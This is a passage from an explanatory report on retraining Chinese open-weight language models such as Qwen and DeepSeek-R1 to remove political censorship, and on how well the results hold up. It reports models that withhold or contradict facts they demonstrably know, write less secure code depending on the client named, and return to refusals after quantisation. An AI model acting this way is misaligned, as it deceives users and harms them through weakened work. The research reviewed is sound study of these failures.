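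Microsoft tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that R1 had blocked. It used two measures. One was the share of previously blocked questions that the model now answered, and the other was a "satisfaction" score from 0 to 4 for how relevant the answer was to the question. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent, the same as R1 1776, and had a higher satisfaction score. (The card describes these samples as "blocked", which must be a slip for "unblocked" given how Microsoft defines the measure.)

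The result for R1 1776 may be more informative than the one for Microsoft's own model. Microsoft had no reason to favor Perplexity's work and used its own prompts, so the result is some outside confirmation that R1 1776 rarely refuses. But neither measure assesses accuracy, so a relevant answer that repeated the official position could presumably count as a success on both.

Microsoft included the safety examples to reduce harmful output. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether a model will help with harmful tasks such as cybercrime or making chemical weapons, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. A model can therefore be trained to discuss Tiananmen without becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. Microsoft warns that the model may retain other biases from R1 and that it probably works best in English and Chinese.

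### Arete-27B

The best-documented recent example is Arete-27B. Nous Research, an American company that builds and retrains open-weight models, released it in November 2026 with the training data and the full test. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes retraining Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Nous Research chose that model because it was the strongest that could run locally and because it often refused, deflected or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's framing.

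Nous built the test before the training data. The test has 803 prompts in seven categories: freedom of expression, state ideology, the state versus the free market, education, data privacy and surveillance, democracy, and the environment. Each prompt is based on an English-language statute, news article or research report, and no source supplied more than 13 prompts. From each source, Nous extracted two to four facts that a good answer should contain, and noted China's official wording on the subject.

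An LLM judge, Grok 4.7, then graded each answer without being told which model had written it. It recorded whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each required fact. It also flagged passages that adopted the Chinese state's account, and had to quote the phrase each time. Passages that quoted the official line to identify it as such didn't count. Nous developed the judge's instructions on 25 prompts that its staff had graded by hand, and revised the instructions three times where the judge's grades differed from the staff's.

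An answer gets 5 points for stating every required fact and 4 for missing exactly one. It gets 2 if it states as many facts as it misses, and 1 if it states at least one but misses more than it states. It gets 0 if it states none of the facts or contradicts any of them, even if the rest are correct. A score of 3 requires missing more than one fact while still stating more than are missed, which is impossible because no prompt has more than four facts. An average near 3 therefore reflects a mixture of good and poor answers.

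Nous trained Qwen on answers written by a teacher model called Inkling, which had the highest fact score in Nous's published table and one of the lowest rates of state framing. The leading Chinese models would have been poor teachers because GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both repeated the state's account in about 15 per cent of answers, and training on those answers could have taught Qwen to do the same.

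Nous used only supervised training, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The run covered about 52.8 million tokens in 1,202 weight updates. This is about seven times as much text as Rozado used for LeftWingGPT, but tiny compared with pretraining. Before training, Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test.

| Model | Fact score (0 to 5) | Answers with state framing |
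|---|---|---|
| Inkling (teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, original | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |

The figures for Arete and the original Qwen are for answers without written reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Arete scored 3.07 for facts and 0.6 per cent for state framing, though these results are provisional.

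### Why the fact score rose less

Arete closed about 97 per cent of the gap with its teacher in state framing but only 40 per cent of the gap in fact scores, and 216 of its answers still scored zero. State framing can explain only a small share of those zeros, because fewer than 1 per cent of Arete's answers contained any. In most of the 216, the model must have left out every required fact, contradicted one without adopting the state's account, or failed to answer.

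A plausible reason is that Qwen3.8-27B never learned many of the facts. The test requires details from particular articles, some of which may describe events after the model's training data ends. Models of similar size from American companies didn't do much better. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scored 3.02, almost the same as Arete, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 2.58. Neither tends to repeat the Chinese state's account much, so their low scores probably reflect the limits of what a small model knows. By this comparison, the training may have removed most of the deficit that censorship caused in Qwen's score.

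The score measures coverage as well as truth. An accurate, critical answer about a surveillance law would score zero if it missed the three details that Nous took from its source article. This affects every model in the table, which helps explain why even the teacher fell a full point short of the maximum.

A less favourable possibility is that Arete has stopped praising the state but still avoids some of what the state dislikes. The judge must quote a phrase to record state framing, so an answer that leaves out the arrests or the death toll would lower the fact score without affecting the framing score.

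Training on answers from a better-informed teacher can also lead a model to make up facts. The smaller model can learn from Inkling's answers to write specifically and confidently, but a few thousand examples can't supply every fact that such answers need. It may then fill in details wrongly, and a single contradiction reduces the score to zero. Checking how many of the 216 zeros came from missed facts and how many from contradicted ones would help to separate these explanations, because omission and ignorance would mostly produce missed facts, while invention would produce more contradictions.

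GLM 5.3 had a slightly higher fact score than Arete, yet repeated the official account in 15 per cent of its answers. Training can evidently change a model's factual knowledge and its endorsement of the government by very different amounts.

### Editing the weights

Other companies say they remove a behaviour from the weights without collecting better answers for the model to imitate. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announces modified versions of two Chinese models. The company says it removed the specific weights responsible for political restrictions and kept the models' refusals of harmful requests. It measured the results with its own internal benchmark.

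Interpretic AI released an edited Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. On the 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu, censored answers fell from 98 to 4. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and provides no paper or code. Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. This kind of editing stops a model from declining to answer but gives it no new information about the subject.

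Developers can also steer a model without changing its weights, by adding a fixed pattern associated with a more open answer to its internal activations while it generates text. The effect ends when the operator stops adding the pattern.

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open-weight models for other organisations, uses extra training to make a model forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. It calls this approach "behavioural unlearning" and sells the result as "Westernization". On a 500-question test that Hirundo wrote, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. Hirundo reports a larger fall, from 89.8 to 2.8 per cent, for the general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*). The security researcher Bruce Schneier quoted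 the coding results on his blog and said he would like more details on how Hirundo removed the bias (Schneier (2026), *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*).

### Political alignment and insecure code

Hirundo also tested whether Qwen3-Coder's political training affected its programming. If it did, censorship would be a practical problem even for a company that never asks its model about China. Luria cites two earlier reports of such an effect. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 per cent of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three produced less secure code when the prompt named the US government as the customer.

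In Hirundo's experiment, Qwen3-Coder repeatedly built the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase naming the client in the system prompt changed. The clients were an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Two neutral prompts were included for comparison, one naming a football fan club and one naming no client. The model built 190 apps for each client. Hirundo ran the finished apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

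The attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for the American contractor and 59 per cent of those for the Chinese one. Hirundo describes this as "19% more likely", which is the relative increase, while the absolute difference is 11 percentage points. Nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third of those for neutral clients. Telling the model to write secure code didn't help. With that instruction, 74 per cent of the apps for the American contractor were hackable, compared with 59 per cent of those for neutral clients.

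After unlearning, none of the three differences was statistically significant, and the model built working apps on ten other programming tasks about as often as before. Hirundo concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party fixes it.

The first part of that conclusion is reasonable, since Hirundo ran the downloaded model itself, without an online service's filters. The second part needs more evidence. If Hirundo counted all 190 apps for each client, I calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points for the difference between the two contractors. A small change to the model, even one unrelated to politics, could make a gap that uncertain statistically insignificant. Applying the same amount of unlearning to an unrelated behaviour would show how much of the improvement is specific to the political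 unlearning.

The results also come from a single task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap in a sample of 11. After unlearning, another comparison still showed a significant gap between the American contractor and neutral clients. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the effect had moved from the client's country to the type of organisation. A model may write different code for defence contractors for reasons unrelated to Beijing. Hirundo also says it can't tell from its study whether anyone created the original gap on purpose.

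Uren notes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (2026) that even the apps for the Chinese contractor failed more than half the time. Anyone using this model's code would need other security checks, with or without the political retraining.

### When Qwen's restrictions pass into other products

Many companies fine-tune Qwen for a narrow job and release the result under their own name. In Leybovich (2026), *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, Hirundo tested small "decision models", which other AI systems use to decide what they may answer, search or do. Each model rated how strongly a request should be restricted on a 100-point scale. Hirundo compared each model's ratings within 496 pairs of similar requests, one about China and one about another place.

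Perplexity had released R1 1776 to remove Chinese censorship, but a later decision model from the company rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than the matching requests. The difference was 15.8 points for Cloudflare's model and 23.1 for a third model. All three are built on Qwen. OpenAI's equivalent scored −0.2, but Google's scored 5.1, so a model can have some of this bias without being built on a Chinese one.

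Hirundo's patch, a small addition to the Qwen part of each model, reduced the difference by 46 to 82 per cent across the 17 patched models. A 16-point difference reduced by 46 per cent would still be almost 9 points. No model lost more than one point of accuracy on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests.

These models seem to have kept some of Qwen's restrictions even after training for a different purpose. Distillation does not always pass on such restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The distilled versions of R1 were also largely uncensored. Fine-tuning Qwen, by contrast, starts with Qwen's own weights, which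 keep the effects of whatever political training it had.

### Results from the makers' own tests

Perplexity, Microsoft, Nous, Interpretic and Hirundo each wrote or chose the test that shows their model succeeding. Most wrote the questions themselves. Interpretic took its questions from published research but chose the judge and decided what counted as censorship.

| Retrained model | Test | What counted | Before | After |
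|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous, Qwen3.8-27B | 803 prompts from English-language sources | Adopting the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |
| Interpretic, Qwen3.8-27B | 113 questions in Chinese | Answers the judge called censored | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Hirundo's 500 questions | Censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6 | Hirundo's 500 questions | Censored or party-aligned answers | 89.8% | 2.8% |

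Nous and Interpretic started with the same model, but Nous found a problem in 22 per cent of its answers and Interpretic in 86.7 per cent. Nous's figure leaves out plain refusals, which lower the fact score instead. The tests' different questions and languages must also have contributed to the gap. SpeechMap, a public research project cited in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, found that the earlier Qwen3 models were censored most thoroughly in Chinese, also censored in English, and censored less consistently in Finnish. Interpretic's political test used only Chinese, and Nous's relied on English-language sources, so success in one language may not carry over to the other.

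The large drops in censorship within each test are more convincing than any comparison between tests, because the same judge scored the same questions before and after training. Ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 98 censored answers to 4. But a company can train a model on the subjects or phrases that its own test covers. Nous reduced this risk by removing overlapping prompts, and it published its questions, required facts and judging instructions so others can repeat the work. An outside test such as Ozerov's, which uses several languages and includes everyday tasks as well as direct political questions, would be a better check on all of these models.

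### Removing a bias or replacing it

Perplexity promised unbiased answers, but Nous Research makes no such promise for Arete and says it aims to "reinforce Western values". Nous had advertised an earlier model, Hermes 4, as "neutrally aligned" and free of censorship. For Arete, it argues that the leading AI companies share very similar worldviews, and that open-weight models reduce the risk of uniformity because other developers can retrain them to fit their own values. This argument supports having many models with different values and doesn't require any one of them to be neutral.

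Whether a company has removed a bias or replaced it depends partly on what the model did before. If a model refused to say what happened in 1989 and then learns to give an accurate account, the company has removed a restriction. Correcting a false statement is similar. But if the model described Taiwan's status or one-party rule in the Chinese government's terms, the company has to choose other terms to replace them.

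Nous made such a choice in its scoring rules. An answer counts as containing propaganda if it states the facts but presents the official Chinese line as an equally valid account. This is sensible for factual questions, such as whether the police arrested a journalist, since a denial isn't credible just because a government issued it. But the same rule could penalise even-handed answers to questions of values, such as how much control a state should have over the economy. The test includes a category on that question, which Western voters disagree about.

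The rules also cover only one government's line. Arete's propaganda score wouldn't change if it repeated the American government's defence of its surveillance programmes. Similarly, Ozerov would give a very low score for pro-China lean to a model that had learned to condemn everything the Chinese government does, though that model would be no more reliable than one that praised everything.

Leybovich's matched pairs are better suited to detecting overcorrection. An unbiased decision model scores about zero on them, and one that had become more lenient towards requests about China than towards others would score below zero. Researchers could test chat models similarly, by asking about comparable actions of the Chinese, American and Indian governments and checking whether the model applies the same standard to each.

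The training method affects what is likely to replace the censorship. Arete learned from Inkling's answers, so it may have picked up Inkling's views on subjects like markets, privacy and the environment. Weight edits and unlearning don't need a teacher model in the same way, so the answers may depend more on what the model learned elsewhere. Those answers aren't neutral either, since most assistants lean left and socially liberal on standard questionnaires.

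The effects may also extend to topics other than China. Fine-tuning on two hundred dry answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice, and Nous trained Arete on far more text about subjects with obvious political associations. To check whether such training removed only Chinese censorship, a developer could ask the original and retrained models the same questions about American or European politics. If it removed only the censorship, the two models' answers would be nearly the same.

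## Whether the suppressed knowledge and the old behaviour remain

A retrained model that describes the Tiananmen crackdown accurately may have learned the account from its new training data, or it may have learned it in pretraining and only now stopped withholding it. The Chinese authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008 for helping to draft Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms. A Chinese model that doesn't give this reason for his detention may never have learned about the charter, or it may have learned about it and later been trained to withhold it. If a company retrains the model to give the reason, its weights may still encode the old tendency to refuse, and the refusals could return under other conditions.

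Correcting a model that lacks the facts should take more training than correcting one that suppresses them. Training has to supply missing facts one at a time, since an answer about Charter 08 teaches a model nothing about the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Suppression is more like a single habit that covers many facts, so weakening it can lead the model to state many of them at once. Researchers can test for suppressed knowledge by training a censored model on data that contain no facts about China. Any specific facts that appear in its answers afterward were probably already in the model.

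### Facts that return without being taught

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues ran this test on two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on twelve subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Xi Jinping. The researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to choose their settings, and tested the models on the other 90. Refusals scored higher than false answers in this selection, so it favoured questions that the model answers falsely over those it always refuses.

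The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which answered each question 20 times. Another model split the answers into single claims, and a third checked whether the claims were true. Casademunt and colleagues kept only claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers, which left more than 1,500 facts. Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times, and a judge model recorded whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

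Even before any training, the larger model, Qwen3-32B, left out facts it was able to state. An average answer contained 45 per cent of the facts, but ten answers together contained 69 per cent, so the model often stated a fact in one conversation and left it out or denied it in another.

The training data were about honesty in general. In each example, an assistant, sometimes instructed to deceive, answered a question, and the user then asked whether the answer had been fully honest and unbiased. The models were trained only on the final reply, which was an honest assessment. In a similar dataset the team also tried, the assistant plays a mechanic who tells a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about, then admits the deception when asked. Qwen3-32B generated the data the team chose, so they could not have passed on a Western model's knowledge of China. The team used LoRA, and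 most of its training runs needed a single GPU.

The table gives the results over ten answers. It includes publicly available versions of the two models, in which other developers had edited the weights to stop refusals.

| Model | Facts recovered | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, edited to stop refusals | 42.5% | 38.0% | 19.5% |
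| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, edited to stop refusals | 85.7% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |

Honesty training nearly tripled the number of facts recovered from the smaller model. It helped the larger one much less, partly because that model had already stated more of them before the training. Three much larger Chinese models showed a similar gap between what they normally stated and what they could state. For DeepSeek-R1, Casademunt and colleagues raised the share of facts recovered from 26 to 92 per cent by changing only the prompt.

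Some of the recovered facts could be guesses. For a question about a violent incident in the Hong Kong metro in August 2019, one reference fact is that large protests were taking place in the city that year, which a model could easily guess from the question. But it would be hard to guess that Charter 08 was inspired by Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. Pooling ten answers also counts facts that any single answer might leave out. When the judge rated single answers for accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100, honesty training raised the smaller model's average only from 17 to 40, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 94, so a user who asks once would still often get a poor answer.

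After editing, the smaller model almost never refused, but 58 per cent of its answers contradicted at least one reference fact, up from 45 per cent before. The edit had apparently replaced some refusals with false statements. The same kind of edit made the larger model more truthful, so an edit's effect on refusals doesn't predict its effect on accuracy.

It is harder to say how much knowledge the models lacked. The facts they most likely lacked are those that appeared in none of the ten answers, about 6 or 7 per cent after honesty training, though some of these may still have been suppressed. When a model contradicts a fact, it may have learned the truth and be denying it, it may have learned only the official version, or it may be making something up. Every method left some false answers. Measurement error explains only part of this, since GPT-4.1 mini contradicted one of its own reference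 facts in about 4 per cent of answers, while the lowest rate for Qwen3-32B under any method was 17 per cent.

These figures apply to well-known events, because the instructions to GPT-5.2 specified the most widely recognised aspects of each subject. They don't show that the models had also learned obscure details like those required by Nous Research's test of Arete-27B.

### Ordinary chat data

Casademunt and colleagues also trained the Qwen models on Alpaca, a standard set of general requests and answers not designed to teach honesty. This also made the models' answers to the sensitive questions more truthful. That may be because any further training disturbs the censorship, or because the Qwen models picked up some habits of the Western model that wrote the Alpaca answers.

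To separate these explanations, the team kept the Alpaca requests and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers. Training on these didn't help, which suggests that not just any fine-tuning can undo the censorship. The paper's main text reports lower honesty scores, while the appendix describes the result as quite similar to the original model's. The outcome depended on the source of the answers, even though the requests had nothing to do with China. This resembles the spread of political views from apparently neutral training data, but the evidence is weak because the team compared the datasets on only the ten questions set aside for choosing settings.

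### Recognising a false answer

A model that has learned the truth should be able to identify its censored answers as false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81 per cent of the false answers as false, along with 8 per cent of the true ones. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored on these subjects, did only slightly better, at 90 and 6 per cent. The smaller Qwen model flagged 95 per cent of the false answers but also 29 per cent of the true ones.

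The results were worse when the researchers asked a model directly whether its last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The smaller model reported a problem after 21 per cent of its false answers and 52 per cent of its true ones, which is worse than guessing. Asking a censored model whether it has just misled you is therefore unreliable, even if the same model can judge the answer well when it seems to come from elsewhere.

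This test was easier than everyday use would be because the team left out answers that mixed truth and falsehood. A model might also recognise the tone of an official statement without knowing the facts that contradict it. The recovered facts are stronger evidence of suppressed knowledge, since a model has to produce them itself.

### A decensored model that refused again

If a model's suppressed knowledge can survive censorship training, its censorship may also survive the training meant to remove it. The clearest case is a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1 1776, which Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested at two numerical precisions in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. Companies often quantise a model before deploying it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and costs less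 to run.

The team built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. The program collects candidate topics from the model itself. To test each one, it has the model write six requests for help with the topic and then try to answer them. The topic counts as refused if at least half of the attempts fail. A language model then sorts the refused topics into broader groups.

The 8-bit version of R1 1776 refused to discuss ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, including human rights, the Covid-19 pandemic, and Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. The 16-bit version did not refuse any of them. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

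The wording of the refusals suggests that the old behaviour had come back, not just that rounding had damaged the model. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version produced no reasoning and gave DeepSeek-R1's standard apology. The 16-bit version reasoned about the question and described the protests. Random damage might make a model incoherent or vague, but it would be unlikely to reproduce that apology.

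Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's online service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, about seven weeks after releasing R1 1776.

The finding covers only refusals in one model, so it doesn't show whether state framing returned as well. It also fits poorly with an earlier result from Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, from which the 70-billion version descends, censored only 0.15 per cent of prompts. Rager and colleagues, however, found that the same distilled model refused many topics sensitive in China. The two teams chose their prompts differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement doesn't affect the contrast between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of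 R1 1776, because both went through the same search.

### How rounding could undo retraining

The simplest explanation is that retraining changes the weights only slightly and that quantisation rounds them back to where they were. A basic method of quantisation replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, max|w| is the size of the largest weight in a group, and Δ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group whose largest weight is 200. At 4 bits the gap is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. If retraining had moved a weight from 3 to 10, the change would disappear. At 8 bits the gap is about 1.6, so the change would survive.

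Zhang and colleagues studied models that had undergone unlearning, meaning training to forget particular news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. The training had evidently hidden most of the knowledge without erasing it. When the researchers made larger changes to a smaller part of the model, much less of the knowledge returned, as the rounding explanation predicts, though some versions lost other abilities. *KUDA* (2026) tests a different unlearning method and finds that the knowledge stayed suppressed in both 8-bit and 4-bit storage, so quantisation doesn't always reverse unlearning.

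But R1 1776 reverted at 8 bits, while the models that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved much the same at 8 bits as at full precision. A forum discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers several guesses about the cause. The retraining may have changed the weights by less than even an 8-bit step, or small numerical errors may have been enough to undo what it taught the model. The discussion also suggests that DeepSeek originally trained R1 at 8 bits, so returning to 8 bits may partly restore the original model. It gives no measurements of R1 1776's weights to support these guesses.

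Storing a model at 8 bits can undo a small retraining. In an experiment at Tencent, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026, *DAQ*) trained DeepSeek-V3 to talk in a distinctive style, which they scored from 0 to 2. Training raised the score from 0.215 to 1.709. Storing the model at 8 bits with a standard method then lowered it to 1.081, though general ability did not fall. When they chose the scaling that kept the rounded weights as close as possible to the retrained ones, the style almost vanished, with a score as low as 0.260. When they instead chose the scaling that best preserved the direction of each weight's change, the score returned to 1.718, still at 8 bits.

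DeepSeek-V3 may be unusually prone to this because DeepSeek released its weights at 8 bits. The original weights were therefore already at permitted values, and a small change to any of them would tend to round back. In a model whose weights are spread evenly between permitted values, rounding preserves the average change. If training raises a million weights by a tenth of a step each, about 900,000 round to the same value as before, but about 100,000 round to a value one whole step higher. R1 has the same 8-bit origin as V3, which makes the third guess plausible for the full-size R1 1776. It is a poor explanation for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is based on Llama.

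Storing a fine-tuned model at lower precision can also shift its behaviour, even when almost all of the weight change from fine-tuning survives. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave a small Qwen model a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a model that had been told to love them. At 16 bits, it had about a 55 per cent probability of naming the panda as its favourite animal, compared with 17 per cent for control models, and 8-bit storage made little difference. At 4 bits, one common method raised the probability to about 64 per cent and another lowered it to about 29 per cent, even though their rounding errors were almost the same size and both preserved over 99 per cent of the weight change. Shuffling the errors among neighbouring weights, without changing the size of the errors, could strengthen or weaken the preference.

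The preference was much more stable when Masud and Shefa trained the model on ordinary text that mentioned pandas openly. Perplexity also trained its model on explicit answers, so it seems that model should have been stable too. This makes the return of censorship at 8-bit precision more puzzling.

Results on ordinary safety refusals are similarly mixed. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. The 8-bit copies showed no net change in how often they complied with harmful requests, although in one test the outcome changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. At 4 bits, one model complied more often in one test, another less often in a different test, and the third showed no significant change. The pattern of rounding errors mattered here too, since random errors of the same size had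 almost no effect on average.

Quantisation does not always restore a model's earlier behaviour, so it does not by itself explain why R1 1776 reverted. The best-supported explanation is that retraining left R1 1776 able to return to its censored responses after small changes in its weights, but nobody has yet shown which changes brought them back. A decensored model's test results apply only to the precision at which the developer tested it. Perplexity's download page for the full-size R1 1776 offers 16-bit weights and links to twelve quantised versions, each of which would need its own test.

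## Whether values learned in pretraining are harder to change

A common view is that the values a model learns in pretraining are hard to change, while those a company adds afterwards can be removed with a little more training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) bases a procedure for correcting a model's values on this idea. Developers try the cheaper interventions first. If none of them changes a value enough, they classify it as "pre-train locked" and go back to pretraining on specially selected text.

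If learning a value early makes it harder to change, a political lean that a model picked up from web text should survive most retraining, and a government position that a company trained in later should be easy to remove.

### A thousand examples

The best-known source for the view that fine-tuning changes only a model's surface behavior is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

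Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, about 750,000 tokens. The requests varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The model also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

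This tested helpfulness, not political or moral views. Safety was the closest it came to testing values. Only 13 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial from November, still teaches the result as a general lesson that a few good examples can beat many poor ones. The claim about abilities has held up less well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on the LIMA examples with training on 1,000 examples of one task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific examples produced far better results on those tasks, which is hard to explain if post-training teaches only a format.

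Pretrained values could be easy to change even if the hypothesis is true. If taking a side is like choosing a format, then the model learns both sides in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few examples can select either one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this reading. It reports that seven base models already distinguished moral categories in their internal activity, and that post-training altered this structure but didn't create it. This doesn't necessarily mean the base models held particular values, since a model can recognise disloyalty without disapproving of it.

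### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when further training disturbs it. They call this tendency elasticity.

The argument is based on treating a language model as a program for compressing text. A good predictor can store text compactly by giving short codes to words it assigns a high probability. A word with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Training shortens the average code. A model of limited size can't have short codes for everything, so if it must store a large dataset and a small one together, it saves the most space by fitting its codes to the large one.

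Suppose that a developer now adds a third dataset, much smaller than either. The codes have to change a little, and the model compresses the first two datasets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D₁| is the amount of pretraining text, |D₂| is the amount of alignment data, and each Δ is how much worse the model now fits the corresponding dataset. Similarly, when two springs joined end to end are pulled, the stiffer one stretches less. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data should worsen about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text.

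The derivation assumes that the model learns all three datasets as one mixture, each weighted by its volume. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the latest text usually has more influence than its volume would suggest. In LIMA, for example, fine-tuning on 750,000 tokens changed the behaviour of a model pretrained on more than a trillion. The derivation also assumes a particular probability distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

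The theory also does not depend on which dataset came first. Ji and colleagues allow the larger dataset to be the main part of post-training instead of pretraining. In their account, the amount of data behind a behaviour protects it from change.

Their first experiment fine-tuned Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved each model at three points. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones (going back) and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones (going forward). Going back produced a lower prediction error (training loss) in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied. For one Llama 2 7B model, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward, while in another comparison the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. A pull towards pretraining would explain the lower loss, but so would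 the later version having already passed through the earlier one. The outputs of early versions may also be easier to predict.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended up worse. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to the models approaching their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining.

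These results show that a little opposing data can reverse a trained behaviour, as it can in the political cases. They are weaker evidence that the models were reverting to their pretrained behaviour, because the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour directly. It would be more convincing if the models drifted back after training on unrelated text.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still relies on this idea to explain why safety training is fragile. But Ji and colleagues measured sentiment and safety, not political opinions, and the theory fits the closest political case poorly. When the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 began refusing again, it gave DeepSeek's stock apology, which its Llama base is very unlikely to have learned in pretraining.

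### Partisan text in pretraining

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, also tested the effect of political text directly, by continuing the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on it. Both models date from 2019 and have at most about 1.5 billion parameters. The study used six collections of text, which were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites and the same three categories from Reddit.

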